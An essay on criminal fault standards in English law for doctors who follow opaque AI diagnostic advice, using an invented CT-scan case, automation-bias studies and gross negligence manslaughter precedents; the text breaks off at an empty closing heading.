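# Criminal fault standards for professionals who act on opaque AI recommendations

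## The problem: a fatal error, a machine's advice and the question of fault

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove that the accused did something harmful and that there was a fault element (in Latin, *mens rea*), which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that makes the harmful conduct a crime. When a professional follows advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the harmful conduct is often clear. For example, a doctor accepts a computer's incorrect reading of a scan, and the patient dies. Fault is harder to judge, because nobody, including the doctor, can say why the computer gave that answer. As Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. The machine cannot stand trial, so the question of fault falls on the people around it, usually the person who used it last.

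Countries use different tests for criminal fault. English courts can convict a doctor of manslaughter for gross negligence, meaning carelessness so far below the expected standard that it counts as a crime, whether or not she saw the risk. Other tests require that she saw the risk and took it anyway, and several legal systems use a test in between.

### The CT case

An invented case, the CT case, makes the tests easier to compare. A hospital gives its emergency doctors a tool that reads CT scans of the head. The tool reports either "bleed" or "no bleed", without giving reasons, marking the image or showing a measure of confidence. A man comes in with a headache, his head is scanned, and the tool reports "no bleed". The doctor sends him home, where he dies of a bleed inside the skull. Treatment that night would have saved him, so the only dispute is about fault.

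The case has four variants:

1. Variant 1 (no warning). Nothing else suggested a bleed. The history and examination were unremarkable, and the blood on the scan was too faint for an emergency doctor to spot.
2. Variant 2 (unread scan). The notes recorded classic warning signs, a sudden and very severe headache and a stiff neck. The doctor did not look at the scan, although the blood was there to see.
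3. Variant 3 (known flaw). The doctor had read a notice that the tool misses this kind of bleed. She relied on it all the same, because the waiting room was full.
4. Variant 4 (overruling). The tool reported "bleed". The doctor looked at the scan, took the bright patch for harmless calcium, overruled the tool and sent the man home.

Variant 4 is included because doctors can also err by trusting a tool too little, and because they routinely overrule such tools. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a study of emergency scans, the software raised 101 false alarms but also caught six of the twelve bleeds that trainee radiologists had missed. Calcium deposits do cause false alarms in such software, accounting for 16 of the 46 in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*.

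The setting is close to ordinary practice. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared a bleed detector with a first-year radiology trainee on emergency patients at a Danish hospital. In England, the health service had rolled out AI decision support to every stroke centre by summer 2024, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025). That software mainly helps doctors choose a treatment for stroke, so the figure is not a count of bleed detectors. In the United States, 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals.

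NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), allows three products for reading brain scans in suspected stroke while researchers gather more evidence, but only if a healthcare professional also reviews the scan. It restricts ten others to research. Its committee found no eligible evidence on how accurate the software is when used with that review. Professionals may also check the software's advice poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other evidence. This bias is one plausible explanation for what happened in Variant 2.

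### The ladder of fault

Lawyers often arrange the kinds of fault as a ladder, with the most blameworthy at the top.

Intention is the highest level of fault. It would mean that the doctor sent the man home so that he would die. Knowledge comes next. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, gives the example of perjury, where the prosecution must show that the witness knew the statement was false or believed it to be untrue. Recklessness ranks below knowledge. Its modern English form, subjective recklessness, requires that a person is aware of a risk and takes it when doing so is unreasonable on the facts as she knows or believes them to be.

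Negligence requires no awareness, only a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Causing death by careless driving is a crime of negligence, and gross negligence is an extreme degree of the same failure. Under strict liability, the lowest standard, the prosecution need not prove fault for at least some part of the offence. Porter and colleagues note that strict liability is common in regulatory offences. Their summary of the mental element lists only intention, recklessness and knowledge. That fairly describes most serious crimes, but it omits gross negligence, the fault element that matters most to English doctors.

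In all four variants, the doctor wanted her patient to live and believed, or at least hoped, that he had no bleed, so none comes close to intention or knowledge. The dispute is therefore about recklessness and negligence. Picturing these two as rungs on a ladder can mislead, because they measure different things.

In English law, the test for recklessness is now subjective and depends on what the doctor actually realised, while the test for negligence is objective and depends on what a reasonably competent doctor would have realised and done. A doctor can therefore fall far below the objective standard without being reckless. In Variant 2 the doctor ignored textbook signs and never opened the scan, which is very poor care by that standard, but she was not reckless if the danger never crossed her mind. In Variant 3 she was aware of the danger, so whether she was reckless depends on whether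 the queue made the risk a reasonable one to take. With thirty people waiting, she may be able to argue that it did.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives the usual reasons from the law of compensation for judging people by a standard they did not have in mind. A common standard lets everyone count on a minimum of care from strangers, and it saves courts from fitting the duty to each defendant's psychology and experience. It is much less clear whether those reasons justify prison as well as damages, and much of the argument over gross negligence is about that question.

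An objective test still takes into account what the defendant knew. Berz notes that courts in civil cases judge a defendant in light of any relevant knowledge she had beyond the ordinary. If criminal courts do the same, the notice in Variant 3 counts against the doctor under both tests. It is evidence that she saw the risk under the subjective test, and it raises the standard of conduct expected of a reasonable person in her position under the objective test.

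### Punishment, compensation and discipline

The dead man's family may care more about compensation than prosecution, and the rules for compensation are different. They would have to prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that careless treatment caused the death. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published a legal statement on how such rules apply to AI. It covers only private law, not criminal law.

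Compensation also tends to come from the hospital. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an NHS trust owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate and is also liable for its employees' negligence. The claim is less straightforward in Variant 1. Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that the claim fails because reasonable reliance on a wrong output is no breach of duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another firm's summary, interprets the statement as leaving the trust potentially liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. On that reading, the family could recover compensation even though nobody at the hospital had been careless.

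Professional discipline is forward-looking. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, can bring the doctor before a tribunal, which decides whether she is fit to practise now. The tribunal uses the civil standard of proof and can suspend her or strike her off even if no patient was harmed.

In a criminal court the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted defendant may receive a prison sentence, which no employer or insurer can serve for her. One act can lead to all three kinds of proceeding. The Law Commission gives the example of a lawyer who files a document citing cases invented by an AI system: she has almost certainly broken her professional rules, may owe her client damages, and risks punishment for contempt of court. But a finding that the CT doctor was negligent in the civil sense, or that she needs retraining,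 does not show that she committed a crime.

### What makes a recommendation opaque

A recommendation is opaque when nobody can give the user the system's reasons for that particular output in a form she can check. The Law Commission traces opacity to two causes, the first of which is secrecy. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, a judge sentenced a man based partly on a computer's estimate that he would reoffend, and the method behind the estimate was a trade secret. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity but not the second kind, which comes from how modern systems work. They are very large mathematical functions adjusted by training on data, and even their designers may be unable to say what led to a given output.

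*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) contrasts older "white box" medical software, which applies rules that a doctor can follow step by step, with "black box" systems built on deep learning. It also distinguishes decision tools from instruments such as X-ray machines. An instrument records the patient's state for the doctor to interpret, whereas a decision tool gives her an interpretation that she could adopt without further thought.

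Engineers have tried to explain the outputs of black-box systems by adding a second program. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the resulting explanation only approximates what the system did and can mislead.

In the CT case, the doctor cannot check the tool's reasoning, but she can often check its answer by opening the scan herself or sending it to a radiologist. In Variant 2, the tool's opacity did not prevent her from looking at the scan.

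### Three things the doctor may not know

People who say that a doctor "did not understand" an AI tool may mean several things. She may not know why the tool reported "no bleed" for this man, how often it is wrong across many patients (its general error rate), or which kinds of patient, scan or bleed it handles badly (its failure conditions).

Nobody can reliably supply the reasons. Researchers have measured the other two. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and put the sensitivity of such software at 94.5% and its specificity at 95.3%. At those rates, the software misses five or six of every hundred bleeds and raises a false alarm on about five of every hundred scans without one.

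Accuracy is below the average for some types of bleed and some patients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, an earlier pooled analysis, found sensitivity of only about 80 to 84% for subarachnoid bleeds, which can appear as thin layers of blood that are easy to confuse with normal anatomy. For epidural bleeds, which often need urgent surgery, sensitivity was about 75 to 85%. The review *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes a test of one commercial product on 3,605 scans, in which accuracy fell further for patients who had already had brain surgery.

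Roughly 105 of every 1,000 scans contained a bleed in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,960 scans. At that share and the pooled rates, the tool would miss about 6 of the 105 bleeds and correctly clear about 853 of the other 895 scans, so a "no bleed" report to the doctor would be wrong about once in 150 times. If the warning signs in the notes made a bleed as likely as not before the tool ran, the same report would be wrong about once in 18 times. If the suspected bleed were also of a type that the tool catches only 80% of the time, the report would be wrong about once in six times.

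So a "no bleed" report can indicate a remote risk or an alarming one, depending on the patient's notes, the error rate and the failure conditions. The calculation does not use the tool's reasons. The same figures help the doctor in Variant 4. About three in ten "bleed" reports would be false alarms, so it was not absurd for her to doubt the tool, even though she was wrong.

This is a large part of why a tool's error rate and failure conditions may matter more to fault than the reasons for its recommendations. Another part is that we usually blame people only when they could have acted differently. A doctor can learn about a tool's failures from a notice, the trial results or her employer, but she cannot be careless in failing to learn reasons that nobody can give. Medicine has long treated drugs this way. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it works, but a doctor who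 did not know that too much of it is poisonous would have no excuse. Clyde & Co report the Taskforce's view that a professional who does not sufficiently understand a tool will struggle to show reasonable care. For an opaque tool, sufficient understanding can hardly mean more than knowing how often and when it fails.

There is also a case for explanations, because a good one might reveal that a particular output is wrong, which an error rate cannot do. If the tool had shown that it was responding to the wrong part of the image, the doctor could have caught the mistake. Berz therefore asks for both evidence about the tool before a hospital adopts it and help with interpreting each output afterwards. That seems right as a demand on hospitals and manufacturers, but it gives less support for finding a doctor at fault for working without explanations that nobody had given her.

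It is also not always her fault that she does not know the failure conditions. The Law Commission points out that a user may be reasonably unaware of a tool's limits, and that the developer may be unaware too, even after full testing. If that happened in Variant 1, there may be nobody to blame, a situation that philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap.

Knowing a tool's error rate also does not mean knowing that a particular answer is wrong. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and sends some of them false information. The company knows that the system is sending messages but does not know that any particular one is false, and the Law Commission thinks that recklessness might be difficult to prove. A doctor who knows only the average error rate is in much the same position, because she knows that some "no bleed" reports are false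 but has no special reason to suspect this one. The notice in Variant 3 gave the doctor such a reason by naming the kind of bleed that the tool was likely to miss.

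## How well people check automated advice

In Variants 1 and 2, the doctor had no warning about the tool's flaws, so a court applying a negligence test would ask whether a reasonable professional would have caught the tool's mistake without a warning. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people catch such mistakes, first in cockpits and later in hospitals.

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A false "no bleed" report from an AI tool can lead to either. The doctor might notice signs of a bleed but defer to the tool, or she might miss them because the report did not prompt her to look.

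### Why people stop checking

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which student volunteers performed a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students used a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

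A related report, *Automation*, compared people's performance on identical events with and without an aid. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. The report attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. So a professional who misses something while using an aid may be able to spot it without one.

Researchers have proposed several causes of poor checking, including inattention. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other information. People may skip the cross-check, discount contrary evidence, or look at it without taking it in. Workload probably makes all of this worse, since a busy doctor has good reason to spend her time on tasks that no machine is helping with.

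People also learn to trust a tool that is usually right, and its rare errors give them little chance to unlearn that trust. At the average rates given earlier, a doctor who opened every cleared scan would see about 149 correct results for each mistake, and even more if the tool were more accurate. By the time she reached a mistake, she might be checking less carefully.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability keeps pilots alert in computerised cockpits. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The result gives little support to the idea that prosecuting some doctors would make others check better.

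The pilots also tended to falsely remember cues that had never appeared. A doctor who says that she looked at the scan and saw nothing may therefore be sincere but mistaken, which is a problem for any fault test that depends on what she noticed at the time.

### How often doctors follow a wrong answer

Medical researchers usually study the problem by deliberately including wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, after showing them suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately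 experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't transfer directly to a hospital. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of the gap reflects how much correct advice helped.

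In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases alone, then read them again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

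False alarms did not have the same effect. In 14 other cases the AI had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer, and readers cleared more of those cases with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advised manufacturers to prioritize missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. Doing so may take experience, since inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look worse than it was.

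The screening study was small, and the AI-assisted round always came second. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be. How this affected the result is hard to predict, because frequent errors could make readers suspicious, while very rare errors could lead them to stop checking for them.

Other studies give lower figures:

- In a Milan study that AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.
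- *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the result was unnecessary drug treatment.
- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which studied people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students it fell by 9.6.
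- In a trial of lung pathology software, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

Language models produce the same effect, even in doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

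Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed set. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than it might seem because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

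The proportion of competent doctors who follow a wrong answer could be a tenth, or it could be more than half. It seems to vary with the difficulty of the image, the kind of error and the doctor's experience. A court would need evidence about the particular tool and task, because a general finding that automation bias exists would be of little use.

### Whether explanations help

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing clinicians the reasons behind AI advice makes them less likely to follow it when it is wrong. The study was a randomised survey of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether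 the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model that came with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Adding explanations to the biased model did not restore the lost accuracy.

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, suggest why. Heat maps, a common form of explanation, colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. They can highlight irrelevant areas, or look the same for patients with very different conditions. When a map highlights the area a doctor would have chosen, she tends to assume, wrongly, that the model reasoned as she would. McCradden and Stedman also cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which wrong recommendations did the most harm when they came with a list of the patient's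 features that had supposedly produced them.

Citations differ from other kinds of reasons because the doctor can read the source and judge it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

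In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the citations kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought a citation supported it kept their own answer only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support in a citation. Still, the result suggests that plausible evidence for a wrong answer can lead physicians to abandon a correct one more often than no evidence does.

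Some results look more favourable. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected far more infections with AI advice and supporting information than with a standard clinical scoring rule. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Average sensitivity was 0.60 to 0.62 whether participants saw an explanation of the model's output or only its performance characteristics. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a more direct test, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

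On this evidence, today's AI explanations do little to help doctors notice wrong outputs. This weakens both the defence that the CT doctor erred because the tool was opaque and the prosecution argument that she should have insisted on a tool that explained itself.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a machine for long enough may also get worse at the task. This would matter in the CT case, where the obvious way to check the advice is for the doctor to read the scan.

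*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres adopted it and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

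The study was observational, and the patients in the later group were slightly younger and more often male. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, but *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) says that other differences between the groups probably remained too. It also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can greatly affect how much they find. Three months is a short time for people with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If the effect is real, a change in habits or attention seems more likely.

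A Japanese study found no such decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not get worse, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but there is not yet much evidence for it.

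### What reduces the bias

In another aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. All the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had received training, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

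Another proposal is that doctors should form their own view before seeing the AI's, so that they have to examine the case themselves. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received the AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved overall diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, but this result does not show which order better protects doctors from a wrong answer. The dermatology physicians committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

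Showing users how often a tool errs is easy, and in the strep throat study it worked about as well as showing explanations. It is less clear whether it helps people reject wrong advice. Experience helps more reliably, but even the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Researchers have measured the bias much more often than they have measured remedies for it, and nobody can yet tell a hospital how much a given precaution will reduce such errors. Official guidance such as NICE's relies heavily on human review. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that such arrangements depend on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

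### When most colleagues would have missed it too

Suppose one of the ten screening readers had missed a cancer in a real patient while using the AI, and the patient had died. The reader's lawyer could call an expert to testify that experienced readers in the same conditions miss most of the cancers that the AI misses. That testimony would raise the question of whether a mistake that most competent people would make can be gross negligence.

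There is a good argument that a mistake most physicians would make cannot be criminally negligent. McCradden and Stedman explain that, in malpractice law, the standard of care depends on what a physician with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances. If most such physicians would have missed the cancer, it is hard to call the reader careless at all, let alone criminally so. Punishing her would also be a clear case of moral luck, because she would be judged more harshly than colleagues who make the same mistake, on account of something outside her control, namely that hers was fatal.

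The reply is that a common failing can still be unreasonable, because the standard is how people ought to behave rather than how they usually do. If most drivers on a road are speeding, a driver who kills someone at the same speed was still driving too fast. In English civil law, *Bolitho* already lets a court reject an illogical medical practice, however common it is. A standard based purely on averages would also drop whenever the profession got worse. If AI did erode doctors' skills, the law would require less of them just as patients came to depend more on their checks.

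People also differ a great deal under the same conditions. McCradden and Stedman cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which some clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation and others rejected every one. This suggests that accepting wrong advice is avoidable, although a clinician who distrusts all AI advice would also reject every wrong recommendation without being a better doctor.

I think much depends on whether people usually fail to look at the evidence or look at it and miss something. The screening readers' eyes moved over the images almost as often as before, but they still missed the cancers. A doctor cannot simply decide to see what most experts would miss, so it would be harsh to treat her failure as a crime. Failing to open a scan is different, because any doctor can decide to open one.

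This separates the variants of the CT case fairly well. In Variant 1 the blood was too faint for an emergency doctor to spot, so the argument from common error protects her. In Variant 2 she never opened the scan, and experiments on people who did look cannot show that most doctors would also have skipped it. Even if a survey found that most of her colleagues skipped the scan too, the reply about speeding drivers would apply, at least where the notes held such clear warning signs. Calling her carelessness gross would be a further step, and a jury might reasonably hesitate to take it if her whole department worked that way.

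Automation bias explains why people fail to notice a danger, so it does little to help the doctor in Variant 3, who had noticed it. The doctor in Variant 4 made the opposite mistake, but she could also argue that it is common. When the dermatology physicians started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer about 36% of the time.

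## Gross negligence manslaughter, element by element

In England and Wales, a doctor whose carelessness kills a patient may face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, which means causing death by a grossly negligent breach of a duty of care. Judges developed the offence case by case, and no statute defines it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. *Homicide*, guidance for Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyers, describes two other main kinds of manslaughter. One covers killings that would be murder but for a partial defence such as diminished responsibility, and the other covers deaths from an unlawful and dangerous act, such as a punch. Neither fits a doctor who gave lawful treatment and meant no harm.

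### Six questions for the jury

In *R v Broughton* (2020), the Court of Appeal listed six things that the prosecution must prove. The defendant was not a doctor. He had given his girlfriend a drug at a music festival and stayed with her as she died, without getting medical help in time. 2 Hare Court (2020), a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the list, which amounts to these questions:

1. Did the defendant owe the victim an existing duty of care?
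2. Did the defendant negligently breach that duty?
3. Was there a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach?
4. Was it reasonably foreseeable at that time that the breach gave rise to such a risk?
5. Did the breach cause the death, or contribute to it more than minimally?
6. Was the breach so exceptionally bad that it amounted to gross negligence and required criminal punishment?

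The jury must acquit unless it is sure that the answer to every question is yes.

The first two questions come from the civil law of negligence. In *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal confirmed that negligence has the same meaning in this offence, except that a civil rule about claims arising from illegal activity does not apply. Xiao led a workshop that promoted slapping and stretching as a treatment for illness, and a woman with type 1 diabetes died there after she stopped taking insulin. She had signed a form releasing him from any duty towards her, but the court held that it had no effect because a 1977 statute prevents people from excluding liability for deaths that their negligence causes. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not protect its doctors from prosecution by asking patients to sign a waiver covering the risks of an AI tool.

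Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, so argument usually begins with whether they breached it. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance adopts the *Bolam* test from civil claims, so the prosecution must show that no responsible body of doctors would have accepted the treatment. Inexperience does not lower the standard. A trainee who fills a specialist post must meet the standard of that post, although her lack of training can help her when the jury considers whether her negligence was gross. Special knowledge, such as the notice in Variant 3, counts against a defendant, as in civil cases.

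The third and fourth questions make the offence much narrower than civil negligence, where a foreseeable risk of injury can be enough. Under *Broughton*, a serious risk of death is much more than minimal or remote, and an obvious one is clear at the time, without further investigation. The two questions overlap, but the third is about the danger to the patient and the fourth is about what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Jurors must also disregard whatever the defendant would have discovered by doing her job properly. This rule, from *Rose* (2017), matters a great deal to a doctor who never opened a scan.

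The fifth question is causation. The breach need not be the main cause of death, but if the fault was a failure to get treatment, the jury must be sure that the treatment would have saved the patient. The sixth question has attracted the most criticism because jurors have to decide for themselves how bad a breach must be to count as gross.

### Where the test came from

English judges have been trying to describe the necessary degree of negligence since at least 1807, when Lord Ellenborough told a jury that a man who had fatally injured a woman in childbirth was guilty only if he had shown "the grossest ignorance or the most criminal inattention". *Bateman* (1925) also concerned a death after childbirth, but the defendant was a qualified doctor. The appeal judges said that a conviction required negligence that went beyond a matter of compensation and showed such disregard for life and safety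 that it deserved criminal punishment.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the question in *Andrews v DPP* (1937), a case about a driver. Lord Atkin held that manslaughter requires a very high degree of negligence, which he thought "reckless" described suitably. He also remarked that the word "criminal" was perhaps not very helpful in defining a crime, a complaint critics still make.

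In the early 1980s the House of Lords gave "reckless" a technical meaning that could cover people who had never thought about the risk, and then applied it to manslaughter by driving. That left it unclear whether gross negligence manslaughter still existed as a separate offence. *Adomako* (1994) confirmed that it did. Lord Mackay, speaking for all the judges, went back to *Bateman* and *Andrews* and described an offence with four parts: a duty, a breach, a death caused by the breach, and negligence bad enough to be gross. A trial judge could still use "reckless" in its ordinary sense to convey how bad the negligence had to be, but did not have to.

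Lord Mackay mentioned a risk of death, but earlier judges had spoken more loosely of risks to safety, health or welfare. The Court of Appeal's *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004) held that the risk must be of death. Some textbook editors had argued that a risk of serious injury should be enough, because an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. The court preferred the view of Sir John Smith, a leading criminal lawyer, that an offence of killing by negligence should be kept narrow.

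The court in *Rose* then listed the foreseeable risk of death as one of five elements, and the court in *Broughton* divided that element into two. Most of the expansion from four elements to six only spelled out what earlier judges had treated as part of gross negligence. The longer list probably still helps defendants, because a jury asked separately about the risk of death is less likely to reason backwards from the patient's death.

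### Relying on equipment and colleagues

None of the leading medical cases involved AI, but in several a doctor relied on a machine or a colleague to signal trouble.

Adomako was the anaesthetist during an eye operation when the patient's oxygen tube became disconnected. According to Lord Mackay's speech, about four and a half minutes passed before the first alarm sounded, on the blood pressure monitor. Adomako checked the equipment and gave a drug to raise the patient's pulse, but he did not check the tube connection, and the patient's heart stopped about nine minutes after the disconnection. The prosecution said he had failed to notice that the ventilator's own alarm was not switched on, that its dials were not working, that the patient's chest was not moving and that the patient was turning blue. An expert testified that a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within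 15 seconds.

The alarm was late and did not identify the fault, but Adomako was still convicted because he could have seen what was wrong by looking at the patient.

*Misra* is closer to the CT case. Sean Phillips, a healthy man of 31, had routine knee surgery in Southampton in June 2000, caught an infection and died four days later. For two days his temperature and pulse were high and his blood pressure was low. On Saturday evening another doctor ordered blood tests, and from 9.47 that night the hospital computer held results that pointed to kidney damage and possible infection. Nobody opened them until late on Sunday, when he could no longer be saved.

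The two junior doctors responsible for him were Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava. Srivastava said that he had no password for the computer and expected the nurses to tell him if the results were abnormal. Misra said that he had assumed the results were unremarkable because the laboratory normally flagged anything abnormal. Both men took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, much like the volunteers in the automation experiments who missed problems that their aid had not flagged.

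The jury convicted both doctors, and the judge gave each an 18-month suspended prison sentence. The prosecution relied mainly on signs of serious illness that were plain from the patient's charts, and on the doctors' failure to respond when nurses raised concerns, so the convictions don't establish that trusting a flagging system is gross negligence in itself. One expert said he would have considered failing a medical student who missed the infection. Trusting the system might have been reasonable for a patient who was recovering normally, but it was much harder to defend for this one.

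Courts have sometimes been more lenient about misplaced trust. Two other junior doctors, Prentice and Sullman, injected the cancer drug vincristine into a 16-year-old patient's spine, where it is fatal. The hospital had left them to do this untrained and unsupervised, according to *The road to the dock* (Griffiths and Sanders, 2012), a study of how prosecutors handle medical deaths. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because the trial judge's directions had kept the jury from considering the doctors' excuses.

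In *Rowley* (2003), a later case about a decision not to prosecute, the High Court explained those excuses. Prentice was inexperienced, reluctant to give the treatment and unaware that it would probably kill. Sullman's belief and understanding also counted in his favour. A doctor who sincerely believed an AI tool's report could presumably ask a jury to consider that belief, though it would not guarantee an acquittal.

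The case that most alarmed British doctors was that of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the senior trainee looking after Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome who, as the law firm Stephensons recounts, died of septic shock in 2011. She ordered blood tests in the morning, but a failure of the hospital's computer system delayed the laboratory results until after four in the afternoon. Her lawyers told the jury about the computer failure and the pressures on her team, but the jury convicted her in 2015. The prosecution argued that she already had enough information, including Jack's symptoms and an early blood test on the ward, to see that he was dangerously ill.

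In these cases, the late alarm, the missing flag and the delayed results left doctors without information they might have expected, but no machine gave a doctor a wrong answer. A false "no bleed" report is different because it gives the doctor a positive reason to think the patient is safe. That should make the doctor's mistake easier to excuse, at least where nothing else pointed to a bleed.

### The line between a serious mistake and a crime

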